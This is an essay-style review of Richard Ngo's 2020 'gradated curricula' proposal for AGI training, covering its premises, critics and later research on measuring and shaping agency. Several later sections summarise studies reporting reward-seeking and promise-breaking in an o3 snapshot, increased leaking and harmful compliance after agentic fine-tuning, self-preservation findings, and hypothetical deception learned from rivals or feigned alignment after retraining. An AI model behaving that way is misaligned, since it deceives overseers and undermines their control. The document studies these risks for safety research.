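# Richard Ngo's "Competitive safety via gradated curricula"

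## What Ngo proposed

"Competitive safety via gradated curricula" is a short essay from May 2020 by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI. Ngo proposes training an AI system first in the environments that build general intelligence fastest, which he takes to be the most dangerous, and then moving it step by step into safer ones, ending with plain question answering. He posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, and on its larger sister site, LessWrong, whose archive lists it under 5 May (LessWrong, 2020). He labelled it brainstorming and said he was not trying to justify its claims thoroughly.

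### Background

Ngo's proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe AGI as AI that may surpass human capabilities at many critical tasks. They argue that such systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers so that the network does better at some task. The kind of task, the environment and the measure of success together make up a training regime. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network instead acts in an environment, such as a game, and training makes the behaviour that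 earns reward more likely. Researchers call a system that acts this way an agent.

Developers usually split training into a long pre-training phase, which builds general abilities, and a shorter fine-tuning phase, which adapts those abilities to particular uses. Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, compares the two phases to human history. Over a very long time, evolution gave people abstraction, long-term memory and a sense of what others are thinking. People can now learn a job in a few years, even though evolution selected for almost none of the jobs they do.

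In the same post, Ngo uses "curriculum" to mean the sequence of datasets or environments on which a system trains. He suspects that designing one good enough for AGI will be very hard, and that researchers will therefore try to automate it. The best-known way to do this is self-play, in which a program learns a game such as Go by playing against itself, so its opponent is always at about the right level. This can also happen on a larger scale, with many agents in a rich environment. Each agent's progress makes the task harder for the others, so they must improve too, and nobody has to design the next task. Joel Leibo and colleagues called this an autocurriculum in 2019, and Ngo takes the term from them. He suggests that agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might learn the physics of their simulated world or form coalitions.

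The title also refers to competitiveness, which matters because a safe way of building AGI does little good if developers choose a cheaper or faster one instead. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes how well a system performs, what it costs and how soon it is ready. The worry behind the distinction is that AIs whose goals fit human wishes will lose out to AIs whose goals don't, because some of the latter will cut corners that the former won't. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that doing nothing is quite safe but helps nobody, and separates the competitiveness of the training process from that of the finished product. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the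 work people want AGI for.

The most dangerous regime on Ngo's list is also called "competitive", but there the word means that the agents compete with each other.

### The four regimes

Ngo starts from a trade-off. Some ways of training an AGI are safer and some are easier, and unfortunately, he says, the two are anticorrelated. He picks out four regimes in which the bulk of training could take place, perhaps with some fine-tuning afterwards, and numbers them from the safest and hardest to the easiest and most dangerous:

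1. A language model learns to answer questions correctly. It gets no experience of taking actions in the world, and it may not be goal-directed at all, meaning that it may have no disposition to plan and act towards goals of its own. The trouble is getting it to work. Many researchers, according to Ngo, expect that a system will learn to answer difficult questions much more easily if it first interacts with a simulated world, because experience would then "ground" its concepts.
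2. An RL agent learns a range of limited tasks, such as games. Its goals will probably be bounded and its concepts grounded, but it may do well only on the tasks it has practised. Getting from there to AGI would take a very sophisticated curriculum, and Ngo is not sure that any curriculum would be enough.
3. An RL agent learns general tasks in large simulations over long periods. This environment is rich enough to teach quite general skills and concepts. It also rewards the agent for developing large-scale goals, which reach across wide stretches of the world or of time, and those might make it dangerous.
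4. RL agents train in competition with one another. To the richness of the large simulation this adds an autocurriculum, which could speed up the growth of general intelligence, as Ngo believes it did in humans. But an agent could also learn deception, manipulation or aggression from dealing with its rivals, and then apply them to people.

Ngo says he won't fully defend this ranking. He later explained what the scale measures when Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, asked what "safer" means in posts of this kind. In the comments to *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) answered that the main arguments that AGI is unsafe depend on it having certain properties, such as agency, unbounded goals, and the desire and ability to improve itself. A system with less of these properties is safer because the arguments apply to it less. He granted that safety might not increase steadily as these properties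 weaken, or might not increase at all until they fall below some threshold, but he thought the concepts were still too vague for anyone to tell.

Dai was unpersuaded. According to *AGIs as collectives*, he replied that most types of AGI are probably unsafe, not only the highly agentic ones, so it makes no sense to call a system safer merely because it is less agentic. If Dai is right, Ngo's list is still a ranking by agency, but a developer who moves a system from the bottom to the top may gain very little safety.

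### The curriculum, step by step

Ngo proposes using the regimes in sequence. Using only one would mean choosing between a safe regime that may never produce an AGI and a dangerous one that would produce it sooner.

Training begins in regime 4, where agents compete against each other, and stays there until the agent displays a given level of competence. The developers then move it to the large simulation of regime 3 until it has again made significant progress. It then trains on the limited tasks of regime 2 and finally on the question answering of regime 1. Ngo gives no figure for the competence required before each move and does not say how to divide the training time.

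The developers would need to retrain the system along the way for new observation and action spaces, the sets of inputs it can receive and outputs it can produce. For example, an agent in a simulated world might receive images and produce movements, while a question-answering system receives and produces text. The developers might also modify the system's network architecture during these transitions. Ngo suggests bringing in a pre-trained language model at some point to give the system an initial grasp of language.

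Ngo treats most of the details as optional. Developers could drop some of the regimes or replace them with others he hadn't thought of, and they need not keep exactly the same agent throughout. But they must rely more and more on the safer regimes as training goes on, even though they would expect it to be very hard to train an AGI in those regimes alone.

Ngo's order runs from less safe settings to safer ones. Ordinary caution suggests the reverse, starting a system somewhere harmless and letting it into riskier settings once it has earned some trust. The start is gentle, as the word "curriculum" suggests, only in the sense that general intelligence is easiest to start developing there.

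The order is also the opposite of what developers do with language models, which Ngo admitted made his proposal a little counterintuitive. In 2020 they commonly pre-trained models on text and then fine-tuned them with supervised learning or RL, which he describes as a move from more limited tasks to larger-scale ones. The usual order has held since then. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international report of that name, capability improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the refinement of models for specific tasks after their main training. Ngo thought some change of training regime was likely on the way to AGI anyway, so he asks developers for a different kind of change rather than an entirely new practice.

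### What has to be true, and how to check

The proposal depends on three premises. One is that some training regimes produce less agentic systems than others. Another, which Ngo calls the key hypothesis, is that the safer regimes are hard mainly to get started in, rather than harder throughout. The last, his second hypothesis, is that the system does not retain the dangerous characteristics it picked up in the earlier regimes.

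An invented example shows how much depends on the key hypothesis. Suppose a developer could reach AGI in two years through competition between agents, or in twenty years through question answering alone. Ignoring the middle regimes, suppose the developer switches from competition to question answering after one year, halfway to the goal. If the difficulty of question answering is spread evenly, the second half takes ten years and the whole project eleven. No developer with rivals would accept that. But if the first half would have taken eighteen of the twenty years, the second half takes two and the whole project three. A safety-minded team with a lead might accept three years instead of two.

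In exchange, the team gets a second stage of training that puts less pressure on the system to become highly agentic and pursue large-scale goals. This only settles whether the method is training-competitive, in Hubinger's terms. A system that finishes its training by answering questions might still lose customers to one that can act for them, and Ngo doesn't address that problem.

Ngo supports the key hypothesis with a few intuitions and the example of the deaf-blind writer Helen Keller. He is less confident in the second hypothesis, and very uncertain whether the dangerous traits would fade without intervention. He suggests a possible remedy, which is to find the parts of the network responsible for goal-directed thinking and remove them between regimes.

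Ngo ends by proposing two experiments. The first, which he thought researchers could already run in 2020, would test whether pre-training in a simulated environment helps produce better language models. The second, perhaps a few years off, would test how far the goal-pursuing part of a deep RL system's thinking can be separated from the rest of its intelligence, such as its model of the world, across various architectures. The first experiment bears only partly on the key hypothesis, because a good result would show that pre-training in a simulated world improves language models, but not that it makes them safer. The second bears on whether removing parts of an agent could work as a remedy, since developers can't cut out its goals and keep its knowledge if the two are thoroughly mixed together in the network.

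### The sequence and its reception

The essay is the third of six posts in Ngo's sequence *Shaping safer goals*. In the sequence, Ngo looks for ways to make AI safer by shaping how agents think and what motivates them, without relying on a precise specification of what they should do. He focuses particularly on AGIs that develop in multi-agent or other open-ended environments.

The curricula post still came out first. "Multi-agent safety", which opens the sequence, appeared eleven days later, on 16 May 2020, according to the archive of LessWrong (2020). In it Ngo predicts that the most intelligent behaviour of such AGIs will come from their interactions rather than directly from their reward functions, and he wants developers to instil obedience to humans during the long pre-training phase. "Safety via selection for obedience" (September 2020) suggests ways to restructure the environment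 to encourage this, such as giving one agent the instructions and making another do the work. "AGIs as collectives" (May 2020) compares a large group of cooperating AIs with a single AGI of equal ability. Its sequel, "Safer sandboxing via collective separation" (September 2020), discusses containing such a group by reducing its size or limiting communication between its members. The last post, "Emergent modularity and safety" (October 2021), returns to the idea of finding and removing the parts of a network responsible for dangerous traits.

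Ngo writes in the introduction to *Shaping safer goals* that all the techniques are speculative and that he is "not confident in any of them as research directions", but that he would be excited to see others explore them further.

The curricula post drew only five comments, the first from a reader who doubted that a question-answering system is particularly safe. At the end of that May, Hubinger compared eleven proposals for safe advanced AI. He referred readers to *Multi-agent safety* for the idea of rewarding agents that follow human instructions, but did not include a gradated curriculum among the eleven.

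A fuller assessment appeared in issue 119 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. LessWrong (2020) lists the issue under 30 September 2020 as "AI safety when agents are shaped by environments, not rewards". Its lead item covered the five posts in the sequence that existed by then. Nicholas, the contributor who summarised them, correctly described the direction of the curriculum, in which complex regimes such as competitive multi-agent environments may be necessary to jump-start intelligence, and training may then be able to continue in a simpler regime. He agreed that multi-agent safety deserved more emphasis, but he wanted researchers to build safety benchmarks for multi-agent systems and try Ngo's approaches on them. He said he would find the ideas much more convincing with empirical evidence that they work with current machine learning.

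Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, thought it important and plausible that powerful AI might arise through interaction between agents, and was glad to see some first thoughts about it. But he didn't "particularly expect any of these ideas to be substantially useful", though he wasn't confident that they would be useless either. He wrote that this might be the best anyone could hope for at the time, given how much uncertainty there was about how interaction shapes agents. He too asked for experiments.

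## Does the training regime decide how agentic an AI becomes?

Ngo's ranking of the four regimes assumes that the kind of training largely determines how agentic a system becomes. If every sufficiently intelligent system ends up with goals of its own, moving it to question answering gains nothing. Ngo hardly argues for his assumption in the curricula post, but he defended it more fully in *AGI safety from first principles*, a report he published on the Alignment Forum on 28 September 2020.

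### Six traits of an agent

Power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a well-known worry is that an AI might seek them whatever it ultimately wants. Ngo thinks this applies only to systems whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which would pursue it even to extreme outcomes. He also separates what a system does well from what it wants. Insects help to run complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, not because they want a society. Similarly, he thinks the AI systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are good at winning the video games StarCraft and Dota but probably don't understand what winning is.

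Ngo found the existing definitions of a goal-directed system unsatisfying. For example, it is common to describe an agent as maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, but practically any behaviour maximises some such function. He proposed six abilities instead, each a matter of degree:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model that learns from abstract third-person data might know a great deal about the world without including itself in the picture.
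2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A question-answering system might only consider plans for working through one subproblem after another.
3. Consequentialism: it decides between plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only in part, because they also follow moral rules.
4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
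5. Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best, unlike a person with conflicting desires.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, and doesn't just continue the same pattern of behaviour.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. AGI as traditionally pictured has all six. Ngo adds that an AI's goals matter too, because a highly agentic AI that wanted to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power.

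Scale is the most important trait in Ngo's account, and a commenter on the report pressed him about it. In a familiar thought experiment, an AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the Solar System into a giant computer to work on it. Ngo replied that the story skips over what it means to give an AI a goal. If developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it may learn the goal of solving problems by thinking about them rather than by any means possible.

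Ngo compared this to getting a coffee. Ordering ten coffees would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but people don't usually consider it, because they just want a coffee and aren't trying to maximise the probability of having one. An AI might treat all its goals that way. Ngo was "pretty uncertain" whether the usual training techniques would produce goals of this kind.

### Does agency have to be trained in?

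Ngo's main claim is that "agency is not just an emergent property of highly intelligent systems". He sees it as a set of capabilities that a system develops only if its training selects for them. He can imagine language models improving until they answer questions no human could, without developing any of the six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed itself.

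As evidence, Ngo cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find very demanding are often easy to automate, while things they do without effort are often hard to automate. Since people find scientific research hard but have desires naturally, he infers that it might be easier to build an AI that does science than one that has goals and desires like ours. He suggests that wanting and understanding feel closely linked to humans because evolution selected our ancestors for acting on what they knew. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paradox describes which skills have been hard for AI so far and doesn't rule out that training for a difficult intellectual task would produce goals as a by-product.

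The report covers the same range of regimes as the curricula post, in the same order: systems that answer questions, RL agents that play games, RL agents in complex simulated 3D worlds, and agents in complex competitive environments. Agents in a rich simulation do better if they think strategically over long periods, so training pushes them to become more agentic. Competition pushes harder, because an agent benefits from planning further ahead than its rivals and adapting when they get in its way. In the report's section on alignment, Ngo hopes for training setups that produce intelligent but not very agentic systems.

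He also gives several reasons for doubt. One is that humans may have developed general intelligence because they needed to act in an open-ended world. If so, the same training regimes build both intelligence and agency. This is consistent with the premise, and it is the problem the curriculum tries to get around.

A more direct threat to the premise is that goals may generalise beyond the scale of the training task. No training task will match the scale of everything people want AGI to do, but humans also evolved in a fairly limited environment, and some now hope to influence the world centuries from now. An agent that was always rewarded for collecting resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible. Agents that competed in a small domain might still want to outcompete each other in a very large one.

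Finally, Ngo expects that if several regimes could produce AGI, commercial pressure will favour the most agentic systems because they will be the most useful. An AI that wants to help its users understand the world may be worth more than one that only answers their questions accurately. For a long-term job such as running a company, developers would want an AI with goals that extend over years. So even if the premise is true, developers may not choose the less agentic regimes.

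### Is a question-answerer already an agent?

The first comment on "Competitive safety via gradated curricula" questioned whether the supposedly safe end of the ranking is safe. The commenter argued that a system needs a map and a pathfinding algorithm to reliably answer "how do I get from here to the bank?" To suggest a good advertising slogan, it needs a model of human psychology and business, and the ability to seek long-term goals like maximising profit. The commenter thought this was getting into dangerous territory.

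The commenter also argued that a system trained only to imitate human answers might exceed human competence on some problems. Suppose humans can apply 10 units of "optimisation power" to most problems but only 2 to problem X, because they happen to be bad at it. A system trained on their answers might learn the general skill of applying 10 units to any problem. It would then be superhuman at X, even though its training included no superhuman answers.

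These examples are a real problem for Ngo because he defines agency as a set of abilities, and training on hard questions rewards some of them. A system will probably write better slogans if it can plan and weigh consequences. But nothing in that training obviously rewards it for caring whether a company adopts the slogan, or for noticing that it is part of the world. Training on question answering could therefore select for planning and consequentialism much more than for scale and self-awareness.

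Another commenter accepted the order of the ranking but doubted that it mattered. Using numbers they admitted were made up, they compared the four regimes to options with a 99.6%, 99.7%, 99.8% and 99.9% chance of disaster. The best option is four times as likely to succeed as the worst, but its chance of success is still only 0.4%, and the commenter would much rather do something radically different. Wei Dai had made a similar complaint about calling less agentic systems safer. Someone replied that opinions would depend on how likely people already think catastrophe is. This person agreed that agentic, misaligned superintelligences are bad news, but was less persuaded by accounts of how a question-answerer would develop long-term maximising behaviour. They found it quite plausible that an AGI could be much more intelligent than humans and much less agentic, perhaps even if it were an RL agent.

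In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, Ngo still thought the training regime mattered a great deal. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained primarily by open-ended RL. He thought disaster from that source was a long way off, because feedback on long-term plans in the real world arrives very slowly and he expected sufficiently rich artificial environments to be hard to build. He expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research while they were still far from fully general.

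Yudkowsky rejected the distinction between AIs that act and AIs that only produce plans. Anyone can turn a planner into an agent by adding a switch that routes its outputs to a motor, so he thought the two could hardly differ much in how they think. He said the same about AIs that answer questions, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without "dangerously generalizing internal engines". He also doubted that building rich environments would delay anyone for long, because posing a hard problem is usually easier than solving it. Another participant, Barnes, thought it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it involve quite similar subtasks. Much of the disagreement depends on how similar they are, because the more the two tasks share, the less a developer gains by training only on prediction.

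By 2022 Ngo was more worried about ordinary training. In 2020 he had written that it wasn't yet clear whether AGIs would be agents of the dangerous type. In the first version of his paper on alignment and deep learning, he wrote that AGIs seemed likely by default to pursue undesirable goals. The version he later published with Chan and Mindermann focuses on systems trained first by self-supervised learning, such as predicting text, and then by RL on human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. It describes how such a system could develop misaligned goals that generalise to broad scopes and lead it to seek power. This kind of training doesn't need competing agents or a vast simulation. It still includes RL, so the paper doesn't show that question answering alone would be dangerous, but the danger it describes arises from training much closer to the way developers already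 train language models.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious attempt to build on the premise is by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that answers questions with probabilities attached. To reduce the risk that agency emerges, the group would fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions, or restrict the system to counterfactual queries. They would use it to speed up science, to check the actions that agentic AIs propose, and to help build more intelligent AIs safely.

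Unlike Ngo's curriculum, this plan never uses the dangerous regimes. It also divides up agency differently. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say agency rests on affordances (roughly, what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

Developers train today's assistants to please. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, argues that this teaches a model to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended agency. The warning applies to Ngo's safest regime, which rewards a model for answering questions "correctly" but leaves open who decides what is correct. If human raters decide, the model can earn reward by influencing them, and question answering starts to look more like acting in the world.

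Training doesn't pick predictors at random, so it could produce an agentic one even if few possible predictors are agentic. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of possible predictors, so dangerous agency is unlikely to emerge by accident. But their rarity is weak evidence for that conclusion unless training also has no tendency to find them. A commenter on Ngo's 2020 report recalled a similar criticism by Ben Garfinkel, who said the classic arguments for AI risk show that most possible agents of a certain kind are dangerous without showing that anyone is likely to build one. Likewise, Bengio's argument describes most possible predictors without showing which ones training is likely to produce.

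Bengio and 15 co-authors later made a more formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that the constraints that make their Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. Their guarantees cover agency that arises within the Predictor, but not its use as part of an agentic system, which is Yudkowsky's switch again. One critic of the original plan also pointed out that a system that ignores the effects of its predictions will be less accurate, because people will act on them.

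### Measuring goal-directedness

All of this was argument, and testing it requires a way to measure agency. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer one. Rohin Shah, who had asked for experiments when he reviewed Ngo's sequence, is among the authors. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as follows:

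goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance at full capability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In an invented example, random choices would build a 15 cm tower, the model's full ability would build an 18 cm tower, and the model actually builds a 17 cm tower, so its score is two thirds. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly, provided it did its best.

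The tests used a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block repeatedly, but the measurements were noisy. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment randomly changed its actions or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. To find out what a model could do at full capability, the researchers tested it on each subtask separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and then simulated how well it would do on the whole task with that level of skill.

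The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and that order didn't closely match their capabilities.

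This last result fits Ngo's view that intelligence and agency can vary separately. But the measure covers only goals given in the prompt. A model could score 1 at stacking blocks and have no large-scale goals, or score badly because it was pursuing some other goal. The researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses, and they didn't compare models before and after a change in training regime.

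Behaviour alone can also mislead, because a model may fail from lack of ability or lack of motivation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes, and they could decode from its activity a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. So a language model can have at least some of what Ngo calls planning. The model was also easily distracted. When the researchers left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

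### What happens when the training changes

Several experiments compare models before and after training on agentic tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples of web navigation and coding made models both more capable and more willing to do harm. After training on the coding examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on one set of tasks rose by 33%. On a test of harmful coding requests, attacks succeeded 28% more often and refusals fell by 17%. The model may simply have learned to carry out whatever task it received, so these results needn't mean that it had acquired goals.

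*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a change that is harder to explain that way. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of an AI using tools over many steps, then placed it in scenarios where it could leak information in pursuit of a goal. Leaking rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the training data made no meaningful difference. Training on records that were benign from the start still raised it to 15.5%. The researchers thought the effect would appear only in specific settings. In both experiments the models learned by copying examples, not by RL, so the results are only indirect evidence about Ngo's regimes.

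The closest thing to a direct test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers measured how far a version of OpenAI's o3 model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, comparing early and late snapshots from a long run of RL aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each snapshot on invented documents, teaching one copy that the grader prefers a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and teaching the other copy the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward.

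The gap between the copies tended to grow as RL went on, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. Late in RL, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

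This is good evidence that RL changes what a model acts on as well as how capable it is, which supports the general idea behind Ngo's ranking. In his terms, the model became more sensitive to one consequence of its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether it cared about anything on a larger scale than its next grade, and their definition doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

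Evidence of larger goals is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates self-preservation in current models as only "weakly plausible", based on two studies with weakly positive results. In one of them, which covered 16 models, harmful action was the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Neither study tested whether models gather resources or take preventive action over long periods, the behaviour Ngo's ranking is mainly meant to avoid.

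## Are safer regimes hard only at the start?

Even if the training regime shapes how agentic a system becomes, a developer must be able to switch to a safer one without falling behind competitors. Whether that is possible, and so whether the method is "competitive" as Ngo's title says, depends on his key hypothesis that the safer regimes are hard mainly at the start.

As a second invented example, suppose reaching AGI requires ten levels of competence. In regime 4, where agents compete, each level takes 1 unit of effort. In regime 1, question answering, the first three levels take 10 units each. The other seven take 1.2 units each if Ngo is right, or 10 each if question answering is equally hard throughout.

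| Training plan | Cost if regime 1 is hard only at the start | Cost if regime 1 is hard throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Regime 4 for all ten levels | 10 | 10 |
| Regime 1 for all ten levels | 38.4 | 100 |
| Regime 4 for three levels, then regime 1 for seven | 11.4 | 73 |

Compared with regime 4 alone, switching costs 14% more in the first case and 630% more in the second.

The difficulty of the first three levels in regime 1 affects whether the curriculum is worth using, but not how much extra training the switch requires, because the developer skips those levels. If they also took 1.2 units each, regime 1 alone would take 12 units, and a developer could avoid the dangerous environment with an extra 0.6 units. So Ngo's argument depends on question answering being hard early on and easy later.

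The example also assumes that competence carries over completely. If the system lost one of its three levels in the move, regaining that level in regime 1 would take 10 units, and the total would rise from 11.4 to 21.4.

### Three intuitions and Helen Keller

Ngo gave three intuitions for the hypothesis, though he was still "pretty uncertain" about it. One is that developers can make language tasks almost arbitrarily hard, so they won't run out of ways to challenge the system. He acknowledged that this might take more work than continuing in another regime.

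Developers can now produce such tasks in very large numbers. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had a language model write 259 million programming tasks, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), its paper on a family of open language models. To keep the tasks varied, the team combined 1,304 examples of algorithms and data structures with snippets of real code and random settings for difficulty, subject and style.

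Difficulty was harder to control. The team looked through its maths collection for the problems with the longest reasoning, expecting to find the hardest ones, but most involved checking whether a large number was prime or finding its prime factors. These problems made up 4% of the collection but 70% of the cases in which one of the models solving the problems ran out of space. Training on the collection still worked well, judging by the new models' maths scores. The supply of tasks therefore looks ample, but making more tasks isn't enough to get ever harder ones.

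Ngo's second intuition is about exploration. An RL agent learns from the rewards it finds, and a beginner acting at random may never find any. A more intelligent agent finds them more often, so Ngo thought designers could train it across a wider range of difficulty.

The first part of this is clearly right for language. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) call RL from scratch in natural language infeasible in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, because a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from about 40,000 possibilities. A model choosing tokens at random would have about a 1 in 10<sup>46</sup> chance of producing a particular ten-token answer.

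The idea that designers can take less care later in training has less support. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which RL extended a model's abilities only when pre-training had left enough room for improvement and the tasks were difficult for the model but not yet out of reach. A more capable model can learn from harder tasks, but designers still have to choose tasks of the right difficulty.

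Earlier training can also make exploration worse. Han and colleagues trained two agents to play Go on a 9×9 board. One learned from the games of 100 top human players before starting RL, and the other used RL from the beginning. The second agent won 66% of their games, or 92% when a stricter penalty kept the first agent close to its original style of play. The researchers expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both could play equally well. Still, a system that changes regimes may carry over useful skills, but also habits that stop it from finding better strategies.

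The last intuition is that an agent with experience of a real or simulated world can interpret words as referring to objects in it. Ngo said this claim relied particularly on intuition, since he hadn't seen much justification for it in modern machine learning. His caution was sensible, because language models have since acquired broad abilities by predicting text, without first being trained in a simulated world.

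Experience may still help a system that has to act. In *From Word to World* (2025), researchers trained language models to predict how text-based environments respond to actions before training them to act. RL was then more stable and led to higher success rates. But the models had already learned language, so the experiment doesn't show that experience makes language easier to learn.

Ngo illustrated the overall hypothesis with Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before the age of two but went on to write 12 books and earn a degree in four years. He thought an AGI would be much harder to train from scratch on her inputs, mainly touch and words tapped into her hand, than on a typical person's. Yet Keller didn't learn many times more slowly than other people. Ngo thought this was because evolution had already "trained" her brain, so she could manage with much less data.

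A commenter objected that evolution can design a brain but can't train it, and that Keller did the relevant learning during her own life, before university. This matters little, because Ngo only needs to assume that her brain started out well prepared. A bigger problem is that Keller was never in anything like regime 1. She couldn't see or hear, but she moved around, handled objects and pursued goals. Her case shows that a well-prepared learner can cope with much poorer input, but not whether such a learner could keep improving without acting in the world, which is the question Ngo needs to answer.

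### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Daniel Kokotajlo had described a similar choice in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), which Ngo doesn't mention in his post. "Prosaic" alignment means trying to make AI safe with the kinds of methods developers already have. Kokotajlo conjectured that the most advanced AI would come from combining the best algorithms, objectives and environments, and that leaving any of them out would carry a major penalty.

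Kokotajlo imagined that the best route to general intelligence was to evolve giant neural networks in a varied collection of video games, partly competitive and partly cooperative. A safety-minded developer could train a system from scratch on a safe task, such as winning debates in front of human judges, but would fall behind its rivals. Or it could train a system on the games until it was about as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 80, and then retrain it to debate. Kokotajlo thought the retrained system might only appear to share its developers' objectives while keeping very different ones.

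Ngo's curriculum is a gradual version of the retraining plan. The key hypothesis, if true, would limit the resources the plan needs, but it doesn't address the danger Kokotajlo saw in the plan.

One reply suggested that developers might not need the games, because language contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking anyone could want. Models trained on language might be poor at things like fine-grained physical control, but that wouldn't matter if the main job of the first highly advanced system was to help build the next one.

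Another commenter doubted that predicting naturally occurring text would be competitive, and preferred to train an agent and a question-answerer together so that every update would improve both. They expected a question-answerer added by fine-tuning at the end to give worse answers, because it couldn't draw on the statistical patterns in the agent's main training. If they were right, Ngo's plan has a practical disadvantage, because it leaves question answering until last.

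Kokotajlo then moderated his claim, accepting that the dilemma wouldn't arise if predicting the next word reliably produced systems that weren't agents, although he was sceptical that it would. One of the doubters in the thread later added that they should have been less doubtful, because pre-trained language models "probably aren't situationally aware or agentic".

### What developers did instead

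Developers started with text. The largest *K2-Horizon* model first learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. The team then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully, including records of AI agents at work. The team used RL only after these two stages. Copies of the model acted in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a program scored the results.

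Other developers follow a similar order. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that pre-training usually includes almost no records of agent interactions. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, add such records in a middle stage and list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as models with a comparable stage. OpenAI gives less detail in its GPT-5.5 system card, but it too uses RL to train its models to reason before they answer.

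Predicting text differs slightly from Ngo's regime 1, which rewards correct answers, but like regime 1 it gives a model no experience of acting in the world. Starting this way turned out to be much easier than he assumed. In the invented example's terms, the first three levels took far less than 10 units each, which removes most of the reason to begin with competing agents.

The start is easy partly because the people who wrote the text learned about the world by acting in it, and a model can pick up some of what they learned from their writing. Models now learn from other models in the same way. About 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pre-training data are synthetic, and the team used an OpenAI reasoning model to generate much of the portion it produced itself. Even *ZeroHero* (2026), a method for training very small agents "from scratch", first has them imitate a larger language model's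 successful attempts and then applies RL.

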